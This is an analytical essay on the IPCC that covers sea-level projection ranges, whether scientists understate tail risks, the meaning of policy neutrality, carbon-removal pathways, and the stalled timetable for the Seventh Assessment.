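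The IPCC gave a range of sea-level rise for each of six emissions scenarios, from 18–38 cm in the mildest to 26–59 cm in the most severe. Water expands as it warms, and this expansion accounted for 70–75% of the central estimate. Melting glaciers added to the rise, and the IPCC expected heavier snowfall in Antarctica to offset some of it. It also estimated how much ice Greenland and Antarctica were already losing because their ice sheets had recently begun to flow faster, and assumed this loss would continue at the same rate.

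There were reasons to doubt that assumption. Early in 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce the collapse or the acceleration. The IPCC acknowledged that models of some of the key processes did not yet exist.

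The IPCC did make one rough calculation. If the extra ice flow grew in proportion to warming, it would add 10–20 cm to the top of the range, raising it to as much as 79 cm. The IPCC added that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that scientists understood these effects too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound. The 59 cm figure was therefore never meant as a maximum, though a reader who looked only at the table could easily have taken it for one.

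In September 2007, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had directed attention to expected outcomes. They wrote that governments already accepted the basic science and now needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus might exclude or play down (Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints long extracts). The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise this century was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower top, even though new observations had made the ice sheets look less predictable. The 2001 summary had given a figure for how much the West Antarctic ice sheet might add to sea level after 2100. The 2007 Working Group I summary did not mention that ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

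The 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of 9–88 cm. A footnote in the IPCC's 2007 summary explained that the two reports' ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had treated uncertainty in the same way. The top figure was therefore lower in 2007 because the method had changed, not because scientists had found that the sea would rise less. This answers the scientific point, but it also suggests that readers comparing the two reports could easily be misled.

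*A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008) replied on behalf of the assessment, whose Working Group I Susan Solomon had co-chaired. It called several of the critics' statements misleading and rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk. The reply was right that the summary contained the necessary qualifications. The IPCC had not hidden the risk, since its Working Group II volume listed the loss of the ice sheets as a key vulnerability that could eventually raise sea level by about 7 metres for Greenland and 5 metres for West Antarctica.

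Still, according to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, the IPCC authors could have used the flawed ice-sheet models with a warning attached, presented several simpler estimates side by side, or described their range as a probable lower bound. They considered the last option but decided against it, though it would have needed no new research and a coastal planner would have used the number quite differently. In November 2007, governments approved a clearer warning in the IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts*, part of the Synthesis Report, that the upper values "are not to be considered upper bounds".

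Several of the authors later told researchers that they had made the best judgment they could with the information they had. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, agree that new evidence had made the ice sheet harder to predict. But they also attribute the missing projection to how the IPCC chose its writing groups and how their members worked together. Michael Oppenheimer is an author of all three critical papers, so they are not independent of one another.

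### Were the central estimates too low?

Brysse and colleagues collected studies that compared earlier IPCC projections with what happened next. These are the main results:

| Report | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Global temperature | Less warming than projected |
| 1990 | Sea level | Less rise than the median projection |
| Next three reports, taken together | Global temperature | About as projected |
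| 2001 | Sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year in 1993–2006 |
| 2007 | Arctic summer sea ice | Less ice by 2007 than in the models' worst case |
| 2007 | Stronger hurricanes in future | Experts broadly agreed in 2010, a little more cautiously |

They conclude that the IPCC has underestimated change more often than it has exaggerated it. Later assessments support this conclusion for sea level. Under the highest emissions scenario, the IPCC's range for 2100 rose to 52–98 cm in 2013 and 63–101 cm in 2021. The baselines and scenarios differ slightly, but not by enough to explain an increase of about 40 cm in the upper end of the range.

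The rest of the record is less one-sided. Temperature projections matter most, because nearly every other projection depends on them, and the IPCC's were too high once and have been about right since. Two of the other examples also look weaker now. Brysse and colleagues noted that carbon dioxide emissions had been following the highest scenarios before the 2008 financial crisis, but emissions later grew more slowly than in those scenarios. Arctic sea ice reached another record low in September 2012, just before their paper came out, and that record then stood for more than a decade. The comparisons also overlap, since two of the main studies used much of the same data. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons cover a small share of all climate projections.

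Caution has sometimes turned out to be right. A large computing experiment published in 2005 gave a probability of nearly 5% that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 8°C. Brysse and colleagues object that the IPCC made little use of this result in 2007. By 2021, with much better evidence from past climates and recent warming, the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling causes between 2°C and 5°C of warming. Featuring 8°C prominently in a summary would have alarmed governments about a possibility that later research largely ruled out.

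Climate models have also overestimated warming. In several of the new models available for the 2021 report, doubling carbon dioxide eventually caused more than 5°C of warming, and some of those models could not reproduce the warming of recent decades. A simple average of all the models would have exaggerated future temperatures. The IPCC corrected the projections using observed warming and other evidence, which suggests that it has no general tendency to avoid or seek dramatic conclusions.

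The IPCC's central estimates for sea level were too low in 2001 and 2007, mainly because nobody could model the ice. But the charge of understatement does not hold for IPCC estimates in general.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues also propose a reason for the underestimates. Scientists are supposed to be restrained, dispassionate and sceptical, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Dramatic claims provoke emotion, which many scientists feel has no place in their work, and scientists who make such claims risk losing their colleagues' respect. Attacks by people who reject climate science add to the pressure to be restrained. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suspect that it is stronger in large groups that need to agree on a text.

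Their best example comes from research on the ozone layer. In February 1992, NASA warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the hole did not appear, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and an Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011.

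Some scientists think the same thing has happened at the IPCC. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. The NASA climate scientist James Hansen described what he called the "John Mercer effect" (Hansen 2007). In 1978 Mercer had suggested that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, even though no one yet knew who was right, and he believed cautious scientists had an easier time getting funding.

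These accounts make the tendency plausible, but they can't show how much it has changed any estimate. Some of the errors also have a simpler explanation. The processes that modellers leave out because they don't understand them tend to make things worse. Permafrost, for example, holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and the IPCC's 2007 projections did not allow for what it would release as it thaws. Leaving out that release makes a projection too low even if no author is biased against dramatic findings. Groups of scientists can also overstate risks, as IPCC scientists may have done when they reddened the columns of the 2001 burning embers diagram.

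### What a summary loses without the tail

An unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that climate change costs a country 2% of its income and a 5% chance that it costs 50%. The likely outcome adds 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 percentage points to the expected loss, and the unlikely one adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. The expected loss is 4.4%, so a summary that reported only the most likely outcome, a 2% loss, would understate it by more than half.

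The gap grows if people dislike risk. The η that economists use to compare rich and poor can also describe how much worse it is to lose income when little is left. With η = 2, the gamble in this example is as bad as losing about 6.5% for certain.

However, the result depends heavily on the 5%. If the chance of disaster is 1%, it adds only half a point, and the likely outcome dominates again. In 2007, scientists could not supply this probability for the ice sheets. Making up a number would have been wrong, but leaving the outcome out of the table affected readers much as a probability of zero would have.

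The IPCC's way of expressing uncertainty creates a similar problem. In its reports, a "likely" range has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. That leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the value falls outside the range and, if half of that probability lies above it, up to a one-in-six chance of an outcome worse than the top of the range. After the 2013 report, Church, Clark and colleagues, who had written its sea-level chapter, complained in a letter to *Science* that journalists and bloggers had mistaken the top of the likely range for a worst case. They could not offer a worst case because there was too little evidence to say how probable any particular higher level was.

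*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) reviewed decades of estimates and found that upper figures from outside the IPCC were mostly higher than the IPCC's own. It attributes this partly to the IPCC's large number of authors and pursuit of consensus, and notes that the IPCC's headline numbers tend to omit its caveats. Higher estimates are not necessarily better, though, and the IPCC had reasons to distrust some of the methods. One popular method extrapolated from the past relationship between temperature and sea level, which may not hold once ice sheets start to behave differently.

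Caveats also disappear inside the IPCC. Ahmad Elabbar, a philosopher at Cambridge, describes this in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*. A finding about regional risk passes through six rounds of selection between the published research and the summary of the Synthesis Report, and authors cut for space each time. In the Fifth Assessment Report, the first drafts of 12 of Working Group III's 16 chapters exceeded their page limits, and some had to be cut by more than half. Authors usually drop highly uncertain claims unless they concern "areas of major concern". That exception should protect tail risks, but it depends on someone's judgment about which concerns are major.

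Governments have often pressed for changes to summaries, but they have not always wanted the frightening parts removed. In the IPCC's *Government Comments on the Final Draft of the SPM*, Australia called the 2007 Working Group I summary "very weak" on abrupt climate change and asked for a new heading on the subject.

The IPCC treated unlikely but severe outcomes much better in 2021. The Working Group I summary gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 of 28–55 cm with very low emissions and 63–101 cm with very high ones. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, with very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. A dashed line on the sea-level graph illustrated this possibility. The summary used the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" for such possibilities, which included the collapse of an ice sheet, an abrupt change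 in ocean circulation and warming well above the expected range. Governments approved a statement that these outcomes "are part of risk assessment".

The complaint about summaries was justified in 2007 and is much weaker now. But the 2-metre figure still has no probability attached, and it applies to emissions that the same report considered unlikely. A city planning for moderate emissions can learn from the summary that sea-level rise could exceed the likely range, but not by how much.

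### How much evidence should a grave possibility need?

Scientists who demand less evidence will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. Philosophers call the risk of making either mistake inductive risk. Research alone cannot determine how much evidence to demand, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose a false alarm would cost F, a missed warning would cost M, and the probability that the danger is real is p. Acting on the warning has the lower expected cost when

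p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a city would waste $1 billion by building a flood barrier it didn't need, but would lose $19 billion by not building one it did need, it should build whenever the chance of needing the barrier is above 5%. Waiting for 95% certainty would make sense only if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed warning. A scientist who applies the usual demanding standard of evidence to every question has therefore judged how bad each kind of error would be, perhaps without noticing.

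Scientists can also decline to judge. Elabbar, in *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice*, distinguishes between the reliability of an assessment, meaning how rarely it is wrong, and its power, meaning how many findings it produces. Authors can make a report very reliable by saying nothing until the evidence is overwhelming, but then it tells governments very little. In 1990, for instance, the IPCC would not say whether people had caused the warming of recent decades and expected that an answer might take ten years or more. (It gave a cautious yes in 1995.)

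Brysse and colleagues worry that scientists reach conclusions that are too mild (bias), while Hansen worries mainly that they withhold conclusions (reticence). The 2007 sea-level range involved some of both, since the IPCC declined to predict faster ice flow but published a total that assumed the flow would stay the same.

Elabbar himself argues that justice can require IPCC authors to accept weaker evidence for places with little data, for example by relying on fewer studies or on reports published outside journals. One review of heatwave research found 854 study sites, of which 584 were in North America and none in Africa. If the IPCC demands several good studies before reporting an impact, it will report many impacts in rich countries and few in poor ones, even where poor countries suffer more. IPCC guidance on attributing impacts already allows that it "may be useful to relax these criteria"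 where data are scarce.

The philosopher Stephen John defends fixed, high standards of evidence. Oil exporters and small island states can negotiate from the same IPCC report because its findings are strong enough that neither can reasonably reject them. If authors lowered the standard for claims they thought important, governments that disagreed about the importance would have grounds to dismiss those claims. Fixed, high standards also let officials in other countries use a finding without checking what standard its authors applied. Elabbar accepts that these are real advantages and that weaker evidence can do harm, since a poor country might spend scarce money adapting to a threat that does not exist.

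John's argument is persuasive for claims about what will happen, but it has less force against reporting what might happen. In 2021, a claim that the sea will rise by 2 metres would have failed any reasonable standard of evidence, but the claim that scientists cannot rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres met a high one, because the evidence for that uncertainty was good. The IPCC could therefore report the possibility without weakening its findings. A summary has room for only a few of the countless things scientists cannot rule out, and it is reasonable for authors to choose those that would do the most harm, as long as they say that this is the reason.

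### Have scientists studied extreme warming too little?

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, used software to count how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming, and compared the counts with the probability of reaching that level. They found far more mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C than the probabilities would justify, and far fewer of 3°C and above. A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), found that the first four assessments mentioned warming above and below 2°C about equally often. In the Sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2°C, although warming is still expected to exceed 2°C under current policies.

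The counts fit the suspicion of Marbaix and colleagues that the Paris limits drew research away from higher temperatures, but they are a crude measure. Researchers have to mention 1.5°C whenever they discuss the Paris Agreement, and they can discuss severe warming without giving a temperature. When Jehn's team shared *Betting on the best case* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that many studies refer to high warming by the name of an emissions scenario, usually RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising throughout the century and warming reaches about 4.3°C by 2100. The commenter argued that searching for "RCP8.5" would have shown that almost all research on impacts compared it with a low-emissions scenario. The team conceded that newer estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide had a narrower range than the one they had used, which makes the highest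 temperatures less probable. But they replied that the average had barely changed, so 3°C still received too little attention.

Researchers designed RCP8.5 as a high-end scenario, but many of them later described it as "business as usual", as if it showed what would happen without new policies. A comment on *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* adds that studies often paired it with slow economic growth in poor countries, although such a poor world would not burn that much fuel. These studies overstate the damage because they assume both too much warming and too little money to cope with it.

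Officials relied on the scenario too. *When less warming means more fear*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the US government's 2018 climate assessment, which described emissions growth over the previous 15–20 years as consistent with scenarios such as RCP8.5. That is a fair example, although the assessment added that growth had slowed since 2014. AEI's other example is weaker. It presents Robert Watson, the IPCC's former chair, as having warned in 2013 that the world was heading for very large warming, but he said only that scientists "can't rule out" a rise of 5°C. Scientists who warn about tail risks should expect critics to treat these warnings later as failed forecasts, which gives scientists another reason to keep quiet.

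The argument resumed in 2026 over a paper by Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues that set out the scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, which they considered implausible now that renewable energy is cheaper and many governments have climate policies. Some people mistook the paper for the IPCC's own work. The IPCC replied that the paper came from the wider research community and that the IPCC does not own the scenarios it assesses. This is correct, but the IPCC's reports had helped to make RCP8.5 famous. In 2021 the IPCC called emissions that high unlikely but still used a near-identical scenario throughout its report.

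Extreme warming looks less likely without RCP8.5, but it remains possible because warming also depends on how sensitive the climate is. If carbon dioxide settled at twice its pre-industrial level, the best estimate of eventual warming would be 3°C, with perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5°C. Bad outcomes are possible at lower temperatures too. *Worst-case outcomes of moderate global warming*, a summary of recent research by the campaign group Scientist Rebellion, describes a study that ranked climate models by the severity of the hazards they project at 2°C. The researchers treated the worst tenth as worst cases, which let them study extreme outcomes without assuming very high emissions.

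Luke Kemp, who had worked with Jehn on the 2021 study, took the argument further in *Climate Endgame* (2022). He and ten colleagues called the possibility of climate change causing worldwide societal collapse, or even human extinction, dangerously underexplored, though they did not claim that either was likely. They argued that past changes in climate had contributed to mass extinctions and the fall of some societies, that warming could set off other disasters such as wars, and that a world weakened by warming might not recover from a catastrophe with a different cause. They asked for research on how warming could kill very large numbers of people and how failures could spread between systems, for instance from harvests to food prices to political unrest. They also proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

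Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie responded that scientists should not overstate catastrophic risks either, and that implausible scenarios already received too much attention. Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different gaps in the research. Many studies estimate what 4°C of warming would do to wheat yields or deaths from heat, but they typically examine one impact at a time and assume that governments and trade continue to function. Such studies can't show whether several bad harvests in the same year would bring down a government, however much warming they assume.

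The evidence that researchers have neglected high temperatures is therefore mixed, but the case that they have neglected catastrophe is fairly strong. Better research may still find that the danger is small, as it did for the possibility that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 8°C of warming. Working Group I's next volume is to include a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The IPCC has not taken up the proposal for a report on catastrophe, and its only special report in the current cycle will be about cities.

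## Can an assessment be policy-relevant without prescribing policy?

The IPCC's rulebook, last updated in 2013, requires assessments to provide "relevant" information and reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's current timetable. The IPCC usually describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

The IPCC was more involved in policy at first. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed the new panel and asked it to assess "realistic response strategies" as well as the science, and during the first assessment governments debated policy in Working Group III. Most of the participants came from rich countries, and several developing countries did not want them to work out the terms of a climate treaty inside the IPCC. In December 1990 the General Assembly gave the treaty negotiations to a separate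 committee, which wrote the 1992 convention. After that, the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a scientific body, and by 1995 Working Group III had switched to assessing the economic and social dimensions of climate change.

So the rule came at least as much from a dispute over who should negotiate and where as from any theory of facts and values. This may be why nobody has settled what "neutral" means.

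### Three meanings of "neutral"

Calling a report neutral could mean that it recommends nothing, contains no value judgments, or treats rival values fairly. In an invented example, a report finds that a carbon tax of $50 a tonne would cut a country's emissions by 10% and cost its poorest households 2% of their income.

This finding is not a recommendation, since a government could cite it for or against the tax. The IPCC mostly meets this standard too. Governments had supplied the goal behind its 2018 finding on how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming to 1.5°C. The finding looked a lot like an instruction, but a government that rejects the goal can still accept it. The IPCC's clearer lapses concern method. For example, it said it had "recommended" a common value for every life.

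The finding about the tax contains a value judgment, because somebody decided that the effect on the poorest households was worth reporting. The IPCC makes many such judgments, including the judgments of severity behind the burning embers diagram. It could not remove them all without making its reports useless to anyone choosing a policy. The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown therefore call the claim of neutrality extremely misleading. They argue that misunderstandings of this claim have harmed the IPCC's work and image. That is plausible, because a reader who expects a report without values and then finds some may suspect that its authors cheated. Havstad and Brown want the IPCC to keep the word "neutrality" but adopt a meaning that fits what it does.

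Fair coverage of rival values is a better candidate for the standard. To meet it, a report with the tax finding would also describe the effects on coal miners' jobs, national income and people who live near power stations, so that readers with different priorities could all use the report. The 1995 summary did something like this by describing how total damage changed with the value assigned to a life.

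No report can cover every value, so authors have to decide which ones deserve space. For example, most of the emission pathways the IPCC has assessed assume continued economic growth, so they offer little to someone willing to give up growth to cut emissions. The geographer Noel Castree and colleagues want assessments to be openly political and to show a wide range of worldviews, including those that question growth. Governments might refuse to approve such a report. Still, a practical advantage of fairness is that readers can check it, because people whose values are missing can say so.

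### What IPCC authors think

Many IPCC authors still hold the stricter view that science should be free of values. Gundersen (2020), in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they accepted this as a "regulative ideal", a standard to aim for even if nobody fully meets it. They applied it to their advice to policymakers and to their public statements about politics. But they also believed that scientists have moral responsibilities and should produce policy-relevant work, and Gundersen argues that these beliefs challenge the ideal.

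A defender of the ideal can reply that values may guide the choice of question but should not affect the answer, which is possible for some questions but not others. A scientist might ask how far the sea will rise by 2100 because she cares about people on the coast, and still estimate it impartially. But nobody can say at what temperature the risk becomes severe without a standard of severity. Choosing how much evidence to demand also involves values.

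The 18 experts interviewed for *Science for transformative change* (2024) all drew a clear line between science and policy, although none explicitly defined either. A common view was that science is separate from society and its values. The researchers had contacted about 60 people, and of the 18 who agreed to take part, only three came from the Global South, compared with 35% of authors in the Sixth Assessment. The interviews, held in 2020 in the middle of an assessment, show that some people in the IPCC hold the strict view, but not how common it is.

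### Authors as mapmakers

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired Working Group III for the 2014 report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch have proposed a different division of labour. They accept that facts and values are entangled in any assessment of policy, but they want politicians rather than assessment authors to choose the policy. Authors would start from several possible goals and the values people bring to them, work out alternative ways of reaching each goal, and report the costs, risks and side benefits of each. PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from the Potsdam climate institute where Edenhofer works, describes scientists as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators.

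One attraction of the model is that people can revise a goal after seeing what it requires. The IPCC's 2018 report, for example, set out four illustrative pathways to 1.5°C. In one, people use much less energy, and crops grown for fuel take up 0.2 million square kilometres in 2050. In another, energy use stays high and these crops take up 7.2 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Australia. A government might support the 1.5°C limit until it sees the second pathway, and then decide that it would rather restrain energy use or accept more warming. Authors can describe these options without recommending one.

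Havstad and Brown doubt that assessment authors can hand all the value-laden choices over to politicians, because there are too many. If a team made only ten choices with two defensible answers each, it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maps to show every combination. Authors therefore have to map the few choices that seem to matter most and settle the rest themselves. That is still better than settling all of them silently, but politicians can choose only among the options the authors decided to include.

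### Did the maps favour carbon removal?

The main test case is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Power stations burn plants, which took carbon dioxide out of the air as they grew, then capture the gas and store it underground. Modellers made BECCS a large part of the low-emission pathways in the 2014 report, although nobody had yet done it at close to the necessary scale.

A simplified carbon budget shows why assuming BECCS mattered so much. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 400 billion tonnes left in its budget, emissions have to fall steadily to zero in 20 years, because 40 × 20 ÷ 2 = 400. If a modeller assumes that BECCS will remove 200 billion tonnes later in the century, the world can emit 600 billion tonnes first and take 30 years instead of 20. If BECCS then fails, the world will have exceeded its budget by half.

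Models also tend to schedule removal later because they minimise total cost and discount future costs. Suppose removing a tonne will cost $200 in 50 years' time. At a discount rate of 5%, that counts as about $17 today, so the model selects later removal over any present-day cut that costs more than $17 a tonne. At 1%, it counts as about $122, and many more immediate cuts are cheaper than later removal. The discount rate depends partly on how much people in 50 years should matter to us, so a value judgment helps to determine the pathway a model produces.

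Oliver Geden, a political scientist, and Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist, accused modellers of telling politicians what they wanted to hear, namely that their targets were still achievable despite years of inaction. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony worried that the pathways could become self-fulfilling. After BECCS appeared in authoritative scenarios, governments began to treat it as a real option, and it has featured increasingly in national plans since 2015. Beck and Jeroen Oomen argue that the IPCC has acted as a "corridor-maker", narrowing the policy options as well as mapping them, because its pathways leave out more radical policies that look too expensive in economic models.

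Leaving BECCS out would not have been neutral either. Working Group III reported in 2014 that without carbon capture and storage, the cost of meeting a strict climate target would rise by a median of 138%, and many models could not reach the target at all. A report without BECCS would have made 2°C look nearly out of reach, which might have led some governments to give up on it. The 2014 summary also warned that large-scale carbon removal was uncertain and carried risks. The critics also can't easily show that the pathways caused governments' interest in BECCS. Governments that had promised to limit warming but did not want to cut emissions quickly would have been drawn to carbon removal anyway.

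The objection is strongest where a whole class of pathways was missing, because readers can't choose an option that nobody modelled, though they can discount one that is labelled as risky. The 2018 report partly answered this by including the pathway with low energy use, which needed no BECCS. Scenarios in which economies stop growing remain rare.

### What governments cut in 2014

Governments can also limit the information an assessment gives policymakers. When they met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve Working Group III's Summary for Policymakers, they removed material that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed.

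Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, describes the findings that delegates removed. Economic growth had been the largest driver of emissions, and industrialized countries had contributed the most since the industrial revolution. In the latest decade, their emissions were levelling off while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Rich countries disliked the emphasis on history because it implied that they should do more. Emerging economies objected to the emphasis on recent growth, which could count against them in the negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement. Some countries also said the country groups were too broad. Delegates ran short of time and dropped the findings.

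Accurate numbers could count against either group. Imagine a rich country of 100 million people that emits 1 billion tonnes a year, the same as a decade ago, and has emitted 70 billion tonnes over its history. An emerging country of 500 million people has doubled its emissions to 2 billion tonnes a year but has emitted only 30 billion over its history. The emerging country emits twice as much each year and accounts for all the recent growth, but the average person in the rich country emits two and a half times as much (10 tonnes against 4), and the rich country has done more than twice as much of the damage so far. A summary has to put one of these comparisons first. Grouping countries by current income was especially sensitive because the 1992 convention gives extra duties to a fixed list of developed countries, and the new groups implied a different list.

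The authors disagreed about what had gone wrong. According to Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, David Victor, who worked on the deleted material, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. Victor said he would ideally like a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists, but he could not imagine governments agreeing to it. He advised the public to look to national assessments for the most contentious subjects.

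Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also helped write the mitigation report, thought the complaint of government overreach was too simple. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier, about the political implications of how authors present data. They also wanted to keep government approval, because it sets IPCC reports apart from the many technical reports that governments can ignore. Victor replied that earlier talks would not have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the fight that broke out in Berlin.

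Robert Stavins, an economist at Harvard, called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them". He wrote that governments had removed almost 75% of the text in the summary's part on international cooperation. Charles Kolstad, who had led the chapter on ethics, said the summary seemed to be "a censored version of what we wrote", but he thought it would be a mistake to exclude policymakers from the process. Edenhofer regretted losing some material, especially on how well past climate policies had worked, but maintained that the approved summary was scientifically sound.

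Edenhofer was right that the governments did not falsify anything. The country data stayed in the full report and its Technical Summary, and Victor published one of the missing charts in *Science* three months later. But as Victor said, a few countries had blocked findings that many scientists considered robust, which left the summary without some of the most useful information on who emits what.

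### How line-by-line approval creates pressure

Consensus makes this sort of deletion likely. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a sentence, it would be approved only about 14% of the time. The real odds of approval are much better, because governments give way, trade concessions and accept softer wording. But authors know that, in Kolstad's words, "any diplomat can veto any sentence", and they may avoid writing ones that somebody is sure to veto.

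Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* describes pressure from several governments in the talks on the 1.5°C report, drawing on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record. Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway, another oil producer, weakened language on cutting emissions. China wanted to remove a sentence on how far emissions had to fall within 12 years, but did not mind leaving the statistics in a chart. This suggests that governments sometimes care more about how prominent a finding is than whether it appears.

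Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. They could more easily dismiss an unapproved one, though it would be franker. Because authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters, approval is much more likely to remove true statements than to insert false ones. The best protection against such omissions is therefore to publish the underlying report unchanged, as the IPCC does, although far fewer people read it.

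### Should the next reports arrive before the 2028 review?

A report can also lose relevance by arriving late. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second ends at a climate conference in November 2028. The Seventh Assessment cycle began in July 2023. Six months later, governments agreed to publish its Synthesis Report in 2029, but they have not set dates for the three working group reports. In earlier cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree on a timetable.

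The sixth failure in a row came in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for Third World Network, lists the four options that remained at the end:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
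| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four put the physical science report in the spring of 2028. The dispute is over the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear more directly on what governments should do.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before the stocktake ends. They point out that the Paris Agreement requires the stocktake to use the best available science, and that the agreement's members have invited the IPCC to consider how to align its work with the review. The Netherlands said that later delivery would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment. The IPCC's rules partly support these countries, since the panel is supposed to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings where possible.

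India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have argued most forcefully for a longer report timeline. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, adds China to the group. They say that developing countries have fewer people to review drafts, especially when reviews overlap, and that their researchers need longer to publish work the IPCC can assess. These concerns deserve to be taken seriously because so little of the evidence comes from poor countries. Saudi Arabia also objects to a schedule "driven by the political priorities of a select group".

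Both sides have exaggerated about the pace. Luxembourg said the faster schedule was not rushed compared with the Fifth Assessment, but that schedule would have finished the mitigation report in five years instead of six. Bomzan calls writing the reports in less than three years after choosing the authors unprecedented. For the Third Assessment, though, governments agreed on the timetable in October 1998 and had all three reports by March 2001. The work is much bigger now. The Sixth Assessment reviewed more than 66,000 articles and received 200,000 comments.

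Some people suspect that the slower schedule is meant to keep the findings out of the stocktake. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes a former IPCC author who called the opposition to a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about inclusion, which seems the fairest reading. Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas and have an obvious interest in delay, but Kenya's complaint about research capacity could still be true. Many of the poorest countries support the faster schedule, so the slower group can't claim to speak for the developing world.

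No publication date is neutral, because releasing the assessment before the stocktake puts pressure on governments to promise larger cuts, and releasing it afterwards removes that pressure. A rule against recommending policies does not settle which to choose, and each side accuses the other of politicizing the schedule.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls the Addis Ababa meeting the last session at which governments could have agreed on reports in time for the stocktake, because Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said they needed to decide by the end of 2026. Bomzan's account agrees on the main facts but differs in tone. Carbon Brief quotes Skea calling the meeting a "profound disappointment", while Bomzan quotes his closing remark that governments had "made progress" by identifying four options.

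Governments then disagreed about the budget too, since some opposed spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have paid for meetings and daily work, even with money it already had. Governments met online in the first week of December and agreed a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. They postponed the decision on the timetable until the next in-person session. Fewer than ten African countries managed to take part, a negotiator from Chad said, after more than 30 had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. That supports the argument about unequal capacity, though the IPCC needed the online meeting only because the October talks had failed.

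Governments have therefore almost certainly missed Skea's deadline. The deadline may be less strict than it sounds, because authors have kept drafting, and in late 2025 they were working to a schedule that would allow approval in mid-2028.

These accounts do not name the United States among the countries holding up the timetable. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organizations, and Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the IPCC and the climate convention among them. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as an end to participation or funding. The United States once fought over the wording of IPCC reports, but its withdrawal does not settle the argument among the countries that remain.

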